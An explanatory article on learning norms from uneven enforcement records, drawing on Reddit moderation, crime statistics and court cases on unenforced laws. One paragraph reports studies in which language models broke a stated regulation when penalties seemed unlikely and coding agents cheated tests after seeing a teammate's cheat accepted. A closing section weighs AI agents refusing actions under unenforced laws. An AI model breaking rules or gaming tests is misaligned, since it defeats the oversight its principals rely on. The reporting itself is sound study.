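# Inferring Intended Norms from Selective and Uneven Enforcement Records

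## What an enforcement record contains and leaves out

Learning norms from enforcement means using data on the acts a group has punished to work out what it permits and prohibits. The data may be posts that moderators took down, or records of bans, fines, arrests and convictions. People do this all the time, as when a newcomer to a forum watches which posts disappear. Researchers now do it with software, by training a model on the punished acts and using it to judge new ones.

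Reddit is a typical case. It is divided into discussion forums called subreddits, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) trained text classifiers for 97 subreddits on comments that moderators had removed and comments they had left up. Each classifier estimates the probability that moderators would remove a new comment. The best reached an average F1 score of 0.81 (the score weighs missed removals against false alarms, and 1 is perfect). ChatGPT reached 0.70 when given only the subreddit's name, and 0.68 when the researchers added the official rules. So the removals contained information that the rules did not. The team also had chatbots write 50 harmless comments that contained the word "mod", short for moderator, but no complaints. Of 60 classifiers, 16 flagged all 50.

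It is hard to tell whether those 16 classifiers made a mistake. Moderators in those subreddits may want no talk about moderation. They may instead have removed only complaints, and the classifiers, having seen few friendly mentions of moderation, learned to associate the word with removal. Kim and colleagues add that the artificial comments may have read oddly. The removals are compatible with all three explanations, so choosing between them requires some care about what a removal is evidence of.

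### Norms, rules and sanctions

A norm is a standard that classifies acts as permitted or prohibited for some group. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) represents a norm as a classifier inside a simulated agent. A sanction is a recorded penalty for an act, such as a removal, a fine or a conviction. An enforcement record is a data set of sanctions, which may also include unsanctioned acts.

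The word "norm" can refer to three standards, which may differ. The written rule is what a law, policy or community guideline states. The enforced norm is the line between acts that are actually punished and acts that are not. The intended norm is the standard that the rule's makers or the community want people to follow, whether or not anyone punishes each breach. Suppose a road sign gives a limit of 50 km/h and the police stop only drivers who go faster than 60. The written rule is 50 and the enforced norm is 60. The intended norm could be either, and we can't tell which from speeding tickets, however many we have.

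Identifying what an enforcement record misses requires a definition of a violation that does not depend on whether it was sanctioned. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019), a study of the debating forum ChangeMyView, defines a comment as "problematic" if the moderators would judge it to break the rules, "either removed or not".

### From act to record

Before an act appears in the data, someone has to notice it and report it. The enforcer then has to record the report, decide that the act was a violation, and impose a sanction. Cases drop out at every step, and criminologists call the offences missing from official records the "dark figure".

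Offenses drop out of the record at each stage of enforcement, and these losses multiply. Block and Block (1980), in *Decisions and Data*, estimated that 18,179 of 63,046 robberies in Chicago in the mid-1970s, or 29%, ended up in official robbery statistics, which count robberies before anyone has been penalized. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, found that about 35% of the robberies known to police in 16 US states from 2007 to 2016 led to an arrest. Multiplying the two rates suggests that about one robbery in ten leads to an arrest, though this is only a rough estimate because the data come from different places and decades.

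Violations can be missing from an enforcement record for different reasons. Underreporting means that nobody notices or reports a violation, so it never reaches the enforcer. Selective enforcement means that the enforcer catches a larger share of violations for some kinds of act, places or people than for others, either by choice or because it lacks capacity. Enforcer bias means that enforcers treat the same conduct differently depending on who did it or who judges it.

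On a forum, detection, decision and removal can happen in a single step, when a keyword filter removes a comment before any human has read it. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) covers 4.3 million moderation actions on 24 subreddits, and bots took 44% of them. One filter, meant to block transgender topics, removed a comment because the word "entrenched" contains the string "tren". A sanction is also not always a response to the act it is attached to. Almost 40% of the comments in those logs were there because moderators had put the whole thread under review.

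Other sanctions enforce a norm about the author rather than the post. Among the removal reasons that *Who, Why, and How* (2026) counts across Reddit, the most common is that the author has too little "karma", the points a user earns from other users' votes. This reason accounts for 87,123 removed posts, compared with 8,129 for prohibited content. A model given only the text of the posts removed for low karma will wrongly attribute the removals to their content.

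### The sanction rate

One equation keeps track of all this:

s(x) = v(x)c(x) + (1 − v(x))f(x)

Here x is a kind of act, described as finely as the data allow. The sanction rate, s(x), is the share of acts of kind x that end in a recorded sanction, and v(x) is the probability that an act of that kind violates the norm. The catch rate, c(x), is the share of violations of kind x that end in a recorded sanction, and the false sanction rate, f(x), is the share of permitted acts of kind x that enforcers sanction. The first term therefore covers violations that enforcers sanctioned, and the second covers permitted acts that they sanctioned.

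An act either breaks a norm or does not, but v is a probability because a "kind" usually groups acts that differ in ways the data do not show. For example, the subreddit r/fantasyfootball forbids separate threads about one's own team, and Kim and colleagues found that phrases such as "should I use" strongly predicted removal there. Their data did not show which thread a comment was in. The same question may be a violation in one thread and welcome in another, so v for comments with that phrase is between 0 and 1. Better data would move v towards 0 or 1, except where the moderators themselves disagree.

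A classifier trained on sanctions estimates s(x), the probability that case x is sanctioned, but the person using it usually wants v(x), the probability that x violates the norm. The sanction is a proxy label, a recorded outcome used in place of a fact nobody observed. How good a proxy it is depends on c, the probability that a violation is sanctioned, and f, the probability that a non-violation is sanctioned. Neither can be determined from the record alone. Even if f = 0, a sanction rate of 4% could come from v = 0.4 and c = 0.1, or from v = 0.05 and c = 0.8.

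An invented forum with three kinds of comment shows what can go wrong. The last three columns give the sanction rate s(x).

| Kind of comment | v(x) | Same catch rate for all | Filter for off-topic remarks | Filter on the word "mod" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal insult | 0.90 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Off-topic remark | 0.40 | 4% | 24% | 4% |
| Neutral mention of moderators | 0.02 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 29.6% |

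Suppose moderators catch 10% of violations of every kind and never remove a permitted comment. Then the removal rate s(x) is a tenth of the violation rate v(x), and insults still rank as the worst. But a classifier that labels an act prohibited only when s(x) exceeds 50% will label everything on this forum permitted, because even an act that always breaks the norm has an s(x) of only 10%.

Vinitsky and colleagues use this kind of cut-off. Their agents can punish each other with a beam, and each agent's classifier treats an act as approved whenever someone could have punished it but didn't. This is defensible in their simulation because the group's pattern of punishment is the norm, so there is no hidden v to miss. On a forum with a 10% catch rate, the same design would classify insults as approved.

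Researchers who use real removals usually work around the cut-off by balancing the data. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) pairs each subreddit's removed comments with an equal number that were still up, and Kim and colleagues also balanced their data, although moderators remove only about 5% of Reddit comments. Balancing moves the cut-off to the average removal rate. If that average is 5%, a kind of comment that moderators remove 5% of the time now scores 50%, while the insults in the table score 65% and the off-topic remarks 44%. These scores look more sensible, but the average removal rate depends on how busy the moderators are and how badly people behave, and there is no particular reason why the intended norm's cut-off should match it.

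**Uneven catch rates.** If the forum adds a filter that catches 60% of off-topic violations and nothing else changes, the sanction rate for off-topic remarks rises to 24%, above the rate for insults. With no false sanctions, the order of two kinds of act reverses whenever the ratio of their catch rates exceeds the opposing ratio of their violation probabilities. Insults here are 2.25 times as likely to break the norm, so the order reverses when off-topic violations are caught at more than 2.25 times the rate of insult violations, and balancing can't correct this.

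Real catch rates differ by at least that much. In the data of Fogliato and colleagues, police made an arrest in 73% of murders and 29% of rapes. Both are crimes by definition, so v is 1 for each and the difference comes entirely from the catch rate. *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (Home Office, 2026) shows that 10.5% of recorded robberies, 9.1% of thefts and 3.4% of rapes had led to a charge or summons by the end of the year. The figure for rape will rise, since rape cases that end in a charge take 438 days on average to reach one. The Home Office explains these rates by evidence, witnesses and whether victims are willing to engage with the police, none of which affects what the law permits. Using the rates to measure how firmly the law forbids an act would wrongly put theft above rape.

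**False sanctions.** In the last column the catch rate is back at 10%, and a filter removes 30% of the permitted comments that mention moderators. Comments that mention moderators now look like the most serious violation, though almost all of them are innocent. When violations of some kind are rare, even a low rate of false sanctions can produce this sort of error. For neutral mentions of moderators, a rate of 0.3% would yield more wrongful removals than rightful ones.

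False sanctions are less of a problem when they are spread evenly over all kinds of act. If c and f are the same for every kind of act, the equation becomes s(x) = f + (c − f)v(x), and the ranking stays the same as long as enforcers sanction violations at a higher rate than permitted acts. But keyword filters do not spread their errors evenly, and the errors are seldom labeled. Fogliato and colleagues could not tell which arrests in their data were wrongful. Moderation logs are somewhat better, because they can show that a human restored what a bot took down.

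### How often people break a norm, and which acts break it

Most of what scholars know about the gaps in enforcement records comes from criminology, which has mostly studied the prevalence of crime. If p(x) is the share of all acts that are of kind x, and v(x) is the share of acts of kind x that are violations, prevalence is the sum of p(x)v(x) over all kinds. A norm learner needs to estimate v(x) for each kind, and how common each kind is matters much less.

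An estimate of how common violations are can easily be wrong when the inferred norm is right, or the reverse. With a uniform catch rate of 10% and no false sanctions, the record understates violations tenfold but still ranks the acts correctly. Conversely, if a forum has 1,000 comments, 50 of them insults that break the norm, and moderators remove 50 harmless comments and no insults, the 5% removal rate exactly matches the prevalence of violations, but everything the removals suggest about the norm is false.

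An undercount of violations leads to an error about the norm when the missing violations differ in kind from the recorded ones, or, as the 50% cut-off showed, when the learner treats every unpunished act as permitted. *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime* (Biderman and Reiss, 1967) makes a similar point about crime data. It argues that what a new source selects matters more than how much unrecorded crime it uncovers. It also describes "institutionalists", who hold that crime has no valid meaning apart from the organised social response to it. On their view, the enforced norm is the only norm, so much of the difficulty of inferring an intended norm from enforcement disappears.

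Differences in enforcement between places can look like differences between kinds of conduct. Fogliato and colleagues report that police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis and 54% in and around Nashville. Suppose two forms of assault are equally illegal and officers treat them alike, but one is common in Memphis and the other in Nashville. In data that leave out the city, the Memphis form will seem about half as serious. Adding the city to the description of x removes the error.

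### What does the learning

The most common way to learn norms from enforcement records is to train a classifier on sanctions, as Kim and colleagues did. Recent models still treat a post's removal or survival as a moderator's judgment of it. For example, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, group removed and surviving forum posts with patent decisions and conference acceptances as "gatekeeper verdicts". The label fits patent decisions, because an examiner rules on each application, but a forum post can survive because no moderator ever looked at it.

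Some researchers instead build agents that infer norms while acting among others. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents infer them from punishments that everyone can see. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents weigh explicit candidate rules against the behaviour they observe. The experiments contain no sanctions, but the paper notes that a sanction would both provide evidence that a norm exists and motivate agents to comply.

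Language models can also pick up enforcement from text in their context, without being trained to. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave twelve models the role of a company's purchasing assistant and a regulation requiring certified suppliers. Google's Gemini 3 Flash complied every time when the prompt gave only the rule, but 34% of the time when it also mentioned a small fine and an unlikely audit. Several other models' compliance did not change. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) explicitly banned coding agents from cheating the tests and let them read a shared record of their teammates' work. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, against 4% of those who saw only honest work. Acceptance cannot be the whole explanation, since most agents also copied a cheat that the record marked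 as rejected. Vaid suggests that the agents learned a method from the record as well as a norm.

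## Deciding which norm to look for

Someone who only wants to predict which comments moderators will remove needs the enforced norm, and a good estimate of the sanction rate s(x) is enough. A lawyer advising a client on possible charges starts from the written rule. A new moderator, or a program doing a moderator's job, usually needs the intended norm, because the community wants them to make good decisions about new comments rather than repeat past oversights. The choice of target comes before any modelling, and it depends partly on whether an intended norm exists apart from what people punish.

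### Is a norm more than a pattern of sanctions?

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo and colleagues (2024) call a behaviour normative when "a generically conventional pattern of sanctioning" encourages it or discourages the alternative. A pattern is conventional if people reproduce it because of precedent, and generic if it extends across much of a society, so that it applies to strangers too.

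Unwritten norms are the best examples for people who doubt that a hidden standard lies behind enforcement. In a tipping culture, people can tell that leaving nothing is wrong, but they have no agreed formula for the right amount. People also notice when someone stands too close in conversation, but they disagree about the correct distance. With no text or author to consult, it is hard to see what a hidden standard would add to people's reactions.

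The norm is still distinct from the enforcement record. Leibo and colleagues use "sanction" for any expression of approval or disapproval, including gossip and honking a car horn, and most of these never enter a data set.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic argument for the opposing view, that a rule is more than the pattern of its enforcement, in *The Concept of Law* (1961). People who accept a rule treat it as a reason for their own conduct and for criticising others. A judge who fines a shoplifter cites the law against theft. If that law were only the pattern of such fines, the judge would be justifying a fine by observing that judges impose fines. Hart's view also explains how enforcement can be mistaken. When a keyword filter removes a harmless comment, moderators can call the removal wrong only if they have some standard other than the filter.

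A defender of the pattern theory can reply that the moderators' annoyance with the filter is also a pattern of disapproval, aimed at the enforcement. Psychologists call informal rules about how to punish "metanorms", and *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) notes that these vary substantially between societies. The defender can also count the sanctions that people would impose if someone broke the norm, which would explain how a village that has never had a murder can still have a norm against it.

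These replies are reasonable, but they bring the theory very close to the idea of an intended norm. If the norm includes reversals, complaints and sanctions that nobody has yet had cause to impose, a record of past penalties is only evidence about it. Someone analyzing a data set would then do much the same work under either view.

One experiment suggests that people can distinguish a rule from its enforcement when they see both. Columbus, Feld and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioural Responses to Unfair Institutions*, had 1,038 people play an online game in groups of six. Each player received ten points a round, and a rule required them to put at least five into a shared account. Some groups had no audits. In groups with fair audits, every player had a 20% chance of being checked. In groups with biased audits, "red" players had a 30% chance and "blue" players had a 10% chance. Everyone knew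 the odds, and a player caught giving too little paid a fine of twice the shortfall.

Players who faced audits, whether fair or biased, expected opinions about the proper contribution to lie closer together than players without audits did. If players had taken their norms from enforcement, biased audits might have suggested a laxer standard for blue players and left people less sure what others thought right. Biased audits did produce less compliance than fair ones, but they did not make the rule less clear. These players had the rule in writing, though, and a person who saw only the fines would have had much less evidence of what it was.

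### Law in books and law in action

Lawyers describe the difference between written and enforced norms as "law in books and law in action", after the title of a 1910 article by the American jurist Roscoe Pound. The phrase covers two gaps. Courts may decide cases differently from what a statute seems to require, and officials and citizens may behave differently from what legal doctrine requires. A norm learner should treat a line of judgments that departs from the text as good evidence that the rule has changed, because the judgments come with reasons and official authority. A fall in arrests is weaker evidence because it comes with neither.

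The legal scholar Joseph Goldstein (1998), in *Police Discretion Not to Invoke the Criminal Process*, an article first published in 1960, argued that police decisions not to act largely determine the outer limit of law enforcement. He distinguished three levels:

- **Total enforcement** would mean acting on every violation. The law itself prevents this, because it restricts searches, arrests and questioning.
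- **Full enforcement** would mean pursuing every violation that the police can lawfully pursue.
- **Actual enforcement** is what remains after the police, short of time and staff, have let some cases go, usually out of public view.

An enforcement record includes only the cases where a rule was enforced, and it matters why other cases are missing. If police make few drug arrests in private homes because they need a warrant to enter, the gap reflects a norm about privacy and isn't evidence that drug use at home is allowed. Similarly, Goldstein describes police sparing drug offenders who inform on more serious offenders. An officer who does this has not decided that the informer's conduct was acceptable.

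An officer who lets someone go may have overlooked a violation or may have concluded that there wasn't one. Only the second is direct evidence about the norm, but the record is blank in both cases. Police leaders could fill in some of these blanks by stating their priorities. In *Police discretion*, adapted from a 1963 talk, Herman Goldstein complained that they avoided the hard job of deciding at the policy level which goals to pursue.

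Living with little enforcement also doesn't necessarily mean that people have agreed to it. The legal scholar Alexandra Natapoff argued in *Underenforcement* (2006) that the state often fails to enforce the law in poor and politically weak communities, and that this deprives residents of protection. Residents who call the police about a burglary and get no answer still want burglary to be prohibited. A model that learned local norms from local arrests could wrongly predict that these residents accept burglary.

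### Can a law lapse through disuse?

Courts have disagreed about whether a law still binds anyone after decades without enforcement. In 1872 and 1873 the legislature of Washington, D.C. passed two acts that made it a crime for restaurants to refuse customers because of their race. An offender faced a $100 fine and the loss of the restaurant's licence for a year. For about 75 years, officials licensed restaurants without regard to either act.

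*Eat Anywhere!* (2017), a history by the city's public broadcaster, WETA, describes how campaigners tested these "lost laws" in 1950. The civil rights activist Mary Church Terrell and her companions asked for service at Thompson's Restaurant, and the staff refused. The city's commissioners then announced that the laws might still be enforceable and that they would review the next case. Terrell returned with a new group on February 28, the restaurant refused again, and the city prosecuted.

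The U.S. Supreme Court held in *District of Columbia v. John R. Thompson Co.* (1953) that the laws were still in force. Repealing a law, like enacting one, is a job for the legislature, so officials cannot do it by failing to enforce the law. The court accepted that long disuse might justify leniency towards someone who had never heard of the law, but not that it affected the law's validity. A footnote adds that when it is unclear whether Congress gave an agency some power, the agency's long failure to use it can be evidence that Congress did not. The old acts plainly made it illegal to refuse service because of race, so there was no such doubt to resolve.

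Decades of disuse had not repealed the 1872 act, but in *John Thompson Co v. District of Columbia*, the appeals court held that the 1873 act had repealed it as far as restaurants were concerned.

West Virginia's highest court took a different approach, under the doctrine of desuetude, by which a law can lapse through disuse. The case concerned a lawyer, Charles Printz Jr., whose father had discovered that an employee had embezzled from the family's oil company. Printz offered the man a choice between a repayment plan and prosecution. A 1923 statute made it a crime to take money in return for not prosecuting. The last reported prosecution under it was in 1938, and the court found no successful prosecution for this kind of offence anywhere in the country in the previous 20 years. Justice Neely (1992), in *Committee on Legal Ethics of the West Virginia State Bar v. Printz*, set out three conditions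 under which a criminal statute may become void:

1. It prohibits only acts that are wrong because the law forbids them (*malum prohibitum*), and no acts that are wrong in themselves (*malum in se*).
2. People have violated it openly and pervasively for a long time.
3. Officials have had a conspicuous policy of not enforcing it.

The court found that the statute met all three, but only where it stopped victims from seeking restitution. Demanding extra money for silence remained a crime. The gap in enforcement therefore changed the status of one kind of act but not of related acts.

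Neely argued mainly from fairness. People should have notice that the state might prosecute them, and the legislature can restore a lapsed law by passing it again. On this reasoning, desuetude protects defendants from surprise and need not mean that lawmakers changed their minds. But Neely also quoted the *Digest* of the Roman emperor Justinian, under which people can repeal a law by silent agreement as well as by a vote. That is much closer to the idea that the norm is whatever the community upholds.

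If the West Virginia test had applied in Washington in 1950, the outcome would have depended on whether refusing to serve Black customers was wrong in itself, because restaurants had openly violated the acts for decades and officials had conspicuously failed to enforce them. Many restaurant owners of the time would have said that it was not wrong in itself, and no enforcement record could have proved them wrong. Neely thought it obvious that a ban on axe murder would survive 50 years without a prosecution, and that conclusion also came from moral judgment rather than the history of prosecutions.

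The Thompson case also shows that an intended norm depends on whose intention is meant. The legislators of 1873 wanted equal service, but the officials who licensed the restaurants did not insist on it. A model trained on the city's prosecutions up to 1949 would have learned that discrimination was permitted, which described official practice fairly well but not the law. However, sticking to old rules is also risky. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (2023) warns that robots trained on older texts, such as children's stories, may preserve norms that people have since abandoned.

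### Telling tolerance from lack of capacity

Leibo and colleagues describe a road with a posted limit of 65 mph and an unwritten norm that everyone should drive at 75. In their account both norms are real, and a driver might obey the sign one day and keep up with traffic the next. If police on this road ticket only drivers who exceed 75, the tickets can't show whether the intended norm allows speeds between 65 and 75, just as tickets couldn't show which speeds were allowed in the example of the 50 km/h sign.

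The margin could have several explanations. The police may have too few officers and go after the fastest drivers first. They may be allowing for errors in radar guns and speedometers, in which case the margin reflects what they can prove, not how people should drive. Or the authority may have posted 65 expecting people to drive at up to 75, and would have posted 55 if it had wanted 65. Only in this last case is the tolerance part of the intended norm. More patrols would shrink a margin caused by a shortage of officers, and better radar would shrink one that allows for error, but neither should affect a deliberate tolerance.

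The margin can also vary with circumstances. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2019) points out that even a numerical speed limit can depend on visibility and on whether children are nearby. Officers may also give some drivers more leeway than others, for instance because of race, but that difference is not part of the intended norm.

A stated policy is the most direct evidence of deliberate tolerance, but enforcers often have reasons not to publish one. A police force that announced it would tolerate speeds up to 10 mph over the limit would in effect raise the limit. The lack of a published policy is therefore only weak evidence that tolerance isn't deliberate.

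Open violation is more useful because it rules out the possibility that nobody noticed. Neely relied on *Poe v. Ullman* (1961), in which the U.S. Supreme Court considered Connecticut's 1879 ban on contraceptives. Drugstores sold them openly, yet the court knew of only one prosecution, a test case that the state moved to dismiss. Justice Frankfurter wrote that this record "bespeaks more than prosecutorial paralysis". Violators' openness can also be evidence. Neely remarked that Printz would hardly have left such a blatant paper trail if he had thought he was doing anything wrong.

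In *State of West Virginia ex rel. Charles Canterbury v. Paul Blake* (2003), the West Virginia court had better data than most norm learners do. A 1981 law required anyone in the business of buying precious metals or gems to keep records and report each purchase to the police or sheriff within 24 hours. The sheriff of Fayette County searched the available files and found no sign that anyone had ever enforced the law there. An investigator then surveyed the local businesses covered by the law and found that none made the reports. The survey was essential because empty files could also have meant that everyone complied. The court ruled that the law had lapsed in Fayette County and stopped the prosecution of a former pawnshop owner.

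Even so, the evidence for a *policy* of non-enforcement was thin. We would also expect empty files and universal violation if the sheriff's office had never thought about the law.

Another useful sign is how the enforcer responds when someone reports a clear case. An enforcer who merely lacked information should act on it, while one who tolerates the conduct should decline, ideally with a reason. The Washington commissioners prosecuted, which counts against the idea that they had settled on permanent tolerance. But they did so under pressure from campaigners, and their response is weak evidence of what their predecessors had wanted in 1920. The signs can also conflict. In Fayette County, a grand jury had indicted the pawnshop owner on 24 counts, which suggested enforcement, but the court gave more weight to the preceding 20 years of inaction, which suggested tolerance.

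### Why frequent punishment does not show importance

A learner that knows which acts are prohibited still doesn't know how much each prohibition matters. Uneven catch rates make it unsafe to treat the most punished acts as the most serious, and research on "silly rules" by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gives another reason not to. They call a rule important if following it directly benefits someone else, as when a driver slows down, and silly if following it has no direct material effect on anyone, as with a dress code.

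The paper takes its example from ethnographers' work on the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow over a grill and keep the finished arrows warm. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows but used only nine, because they shot most of the game with a shotgun. Others mock the one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers, and he does not socialise with the rest of the village. An observer who counted reprimands might rank feather colour above rules that protect people from harm. The paper calls such rules "silly" from an outsider's point of view, but stresses that they can mean a great deal to those who follow them.

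Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simulation to ask why groups would have silly rules. Each group had 100 agents, some of whom were "punishers". In every interaction, a potential rule-breaker complied only if the bystander was a punisher. Under an important rule, the potential victim gained 1 point if the bystander was a punisher and lost 1 otherwise. Under a silly rule, the victim gained and lost nothing. Agents did not know how many punishers their group had, but they learned by watching interactions, and they could leave the group. Silly rules gave them more interactions to watch, though signaling readiness to punish slightly lowered the punishers' scores.

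When 60% of agents were punishers, staying in the group was worthwhile, but agents who had become unsure of this tended to leave. With a low signalling cost, about 75% of the groups in which silly rules governed 90% of interactions survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before stabilising. When only 40% of agents were punishers, leaving was the better choice, and groups with many silly rules broke up sooner. Silly rules helped only by showing agents how many punishers there were. If agents already had a good idea of this, the rules were just a burden and made collapse more likely.

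An outsider watching one of the 90% groups would see nine interactions about silly rules for every one about an important rule, with the same chance of enforcement in each. The model also predicts no punishment in equilibrium, because rule-breakers comply whenever a punisher is present. Taken literally, the model implies that a perfectly enforced rule leaves no sanctions in the record, however important the rule is.

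Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, tested a related idea with agents that learned only by trial and error. Eight agents at a time gathered berries of 24 colours, each worth 4 points. One colour was poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it, an agent began to earn only 1 point per berry. Without any taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. In a second version, eating the poisonous berry changed the colour in which the other agents saw the eater. Any agent that then hit the marked agent with a "punishing beam" gained a net 15 points, and the target lost 35. In a third version, eating one particular harmless berry had the same consequences.

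In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022), agents with the additional, pointless taboo became better at avoiding the poison. Their groups also earned more in total, but only in the middle stages of training. The researchers explain that the silly rule gave agents more practice at enforcement, which they could then apply to the important rule. Because the researchers supplied the taboos and the rewards for punishing, the experiment shows how a silly rule can be useful but not how one arises.

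The two taboos had the same marks and penalties. Someone with a complete log of the punishments could learn both rules and still not know which berry was poisonous. To find out, they would have to look at what happened to the agents that ate each berry.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe two mistakes that an AI system could make if it ignored this difference. It might expect both kinds of rule to vary equally from place to place, although speeding rules usually differ for a reason and dress codes can differ without one. And if it could not follow every rule, it might neglect them all equally, when it should give up the silly ones first. This does not justify ignoring silly rules in ordinary conditions. The researchers ask, but do not answer, whether having many artificial agents that ignore silly rules, such as driverless cars, would make it harder for people to tell whether their neighbours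 still enforce the rules that matter.

### AI systems and unenforced laws

Some recent proposals would have AI systems follow the law whether or not anyone enforces it. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents should refuse illegal actions even when these would serve the people they work for. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) contrasts an agent that obeys only to avoid penalties, and so has no reason to follow a law that nobody enforces, with one that takes what Hart called the internal point of view. The second agent accepts the law as a standard for its own conduct and would comply without the threat of penalties.

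A law-following agent managing a Washington restaurant in 1949 would have served Black customers when the human managers at Thompson's would not. But a law-following agent working for Printz might have refused to draft the letter to the embezzler, which the court later found acceptable. To do better, it would have had to predict that a court would declare the statute void. An agent that may disregard any law it expects a court to strike down could easily make the predictions that suit it. It seems safer for the agent to treat an unenforced law as binding until a court or legislature says otherwise, and to tell its user about the conflict, although it will then sometimes refuse to do things that everyone around it does.

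AI systems have another reason to be careful about assuming they may do what officials tolerate from people. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful when AI systems take them at superhuman speed or on a much larger scale. Officials may overlook a minor breach because few people commit it and each does little damage. Their inaction is poor evidence that they would overlook the same breach by a million AI agents.

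## Tracing which offences reach the record

Crime is the best-measured case of selective enforcement, because governments have spent decades counting offences that the police never heard about. Their methods split the catch rate into stages:

c(x) = r(x) q(x) k(x)

Here r(x) is the share of offences of kind x that someone reports to the police, q(x) is the share of those reports that the police record as crimes, and k(x) is the share of recorded crimes that end in a sanction. The formula ignores offences that officers discover for themselves. To audit a record, a researcher estimates the three factors for each kind of offence, preferably from a source outside the agency whose work is in question. If robbery victims are twice as likely as burglary victims to go to the police, and the police treat both offences alike after that, the ratio of robberies to burglaries in the record will be twice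 the true ratio.

### The assumption of a constant ratio

Before there were crime surveys, researchers could see only the last of these stages. In *Research on the Propensity for Crime at Different Ages* (1831; English translation 1984), the Belgian astronomer and statistician Adolphe Quetelet conceded that the total number of crimes would probably never be known. He reasoned that crime statistics would therefore be useless unless the ratio between the offences that courts judged and the unknown total was nearly constant.

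Quetelet thought the ratio of recorded offences to those committed varied by offence. For murder it would be close to one, because people rarely vanish without anyone noticing. For theft it could be very low, because victims overlook the loss or do not want to pursue it, or because the authorities have too few clues. He claimed that each offence's ratio would stay the same over time as long as its causes did. As evidence, he pointed to the regularity of the French court figures. Between 1826 and 1829, the number of people accused of serious crimes stayed between 6,929 and 7,396 a year, and the courts convicted 61 or 62 of every 100.

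We would expect steady figures if crime and the ratio were both steady, but also if the courts could handle only about 7,000 cases a year, however much crime there was.

Quetelet's comparison of France with the Low Countries, which still used the French criminal code, shows how much a single stage can matter. In 1826 the Low Countries had about 4% more accused people per inhabitant than France but about 41% more convicted people, because their courts convicted a larger share of the accused, 84 of every 100. Quetelet noted that judges there decided cases without a jury, and that prosecutors may also have been more careful about whom they accused. Someone who had only the conviction figures could easily have concluded that the Low Countries had much more crime.

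A ratio that is constant over time is enough for studying trends. Someone inferring a norm needs the ratio to be similar across kinds of act, and Quetelet expressly denied that it was.

The sociologists John Kitsuse and Aaron Cicourel made a more basic objection in a 1963 article. According to the encyclopedia entry *ethnostatistics*, they argued that criminal statistics are not objective indicators of the crime rate, and that researchers should examine them as products of the agencies that compile them. On this view, researchers would treat a rise in recorded assaults first of all as a product of police activity.

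The objection matters for inferring the intended norm but not the enforced one. One way to measure how far agencies' habits distort the record is to count offences independently of the agencies.

### Asking victims and offenders

Truman recounts in *The Future of the NCVS* that the United States has surveyed crime victims nationally every year since 1973. Interviewers for the National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS) ask people aged 12 or older in a sample of households what crimes they experienced in the previous six months, and whether anyone told the police. The survey is independent of the police, and *Second Major Redesign of the National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS)* points out that it should also classify the same assault in the same way wherever it happens, whereas some 18,000 local agencies record crimes under their own laws and policies.

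*Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) estimates that the police learned of 48% of violent victimizations and 30% of property victimizations that year. A victimization is one crime against one person or household, so a robbery with two victims counts twice. Among property crimes, the police learned of 75% of motor vehicle thefts and 25% of other thefts. Insurers usually want a police report before they pay for a stolen car, which may explain some of this difference. The difference has little to do with whether other thefts, such as stealing a bicycle, are acceptable.

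Reporting also depends on who the victim is. The police learned of 22% of violent victimizations of people aged 12 to 17, but 58% among people aged 65 or over. Violence against the older group was therefore more than twice as likely to reach the police, and a model trained on police records could infer that the norm against hitting teenagers is weaker. Some of the gap may reflect different kinds of violence, and teenagers may report some incidents to a teacher instead.

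Tapp and Coen list several reasons why victims do not report crimes. Victims may fear reprisal, not want to get the offender into trouble, believe that the police would not or could not help, or consider the crime a personal matter or too trivial to report. A victim's belief that the incident was trivial is some evidence of how seriously they take the rule, but fear of reprisal isn't, and if anything it suggests that the offence was serious. Police records don't show which of these reasons kept a victim from reporting.

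Victim surveys have gaps of their own. They miss murders, because the victims cannot be interviewed, and offences without an individual victim, such as drug possession. The NCVS covers households, so it leaves out thefts from shops, and it also excludes people in prison and children under 12. Repeated abuse is hard to count because victims may not remember each incident separately. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, which runs the survey, counts such a series as the number of incidents the victim gives, up to ten. This keeps a few extreme answers from dominating the estimates, but someone whose partner was violent every week will contribute at most ten victimizations.

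For murder, another source can replace the survey. *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics* (Lohr, 2025) compares homicide figures from the health authorities' vital statistics with those from the country's other national source. Both fell from 2023 to 2024. Because the agencies use different procedures, their agreement is good evidence that the fall was real.

Self-report surveys ask people which offences they have committed. They can cover drug use, shoplifting and other offences that victim surveys miss, and they include offenders who were never caught. But respondents may hide serious offences or exaggerate minor ones, and the most active offenders are often hard to find at home. Measuring rare crimes also requires very large samples. These surveys are less useful for learning a norm because researchers decide in advance which acts to ask about. A survey can estimate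 how many people shoplifted, but the assumption that shoplifting is wrong comes from the written rule.

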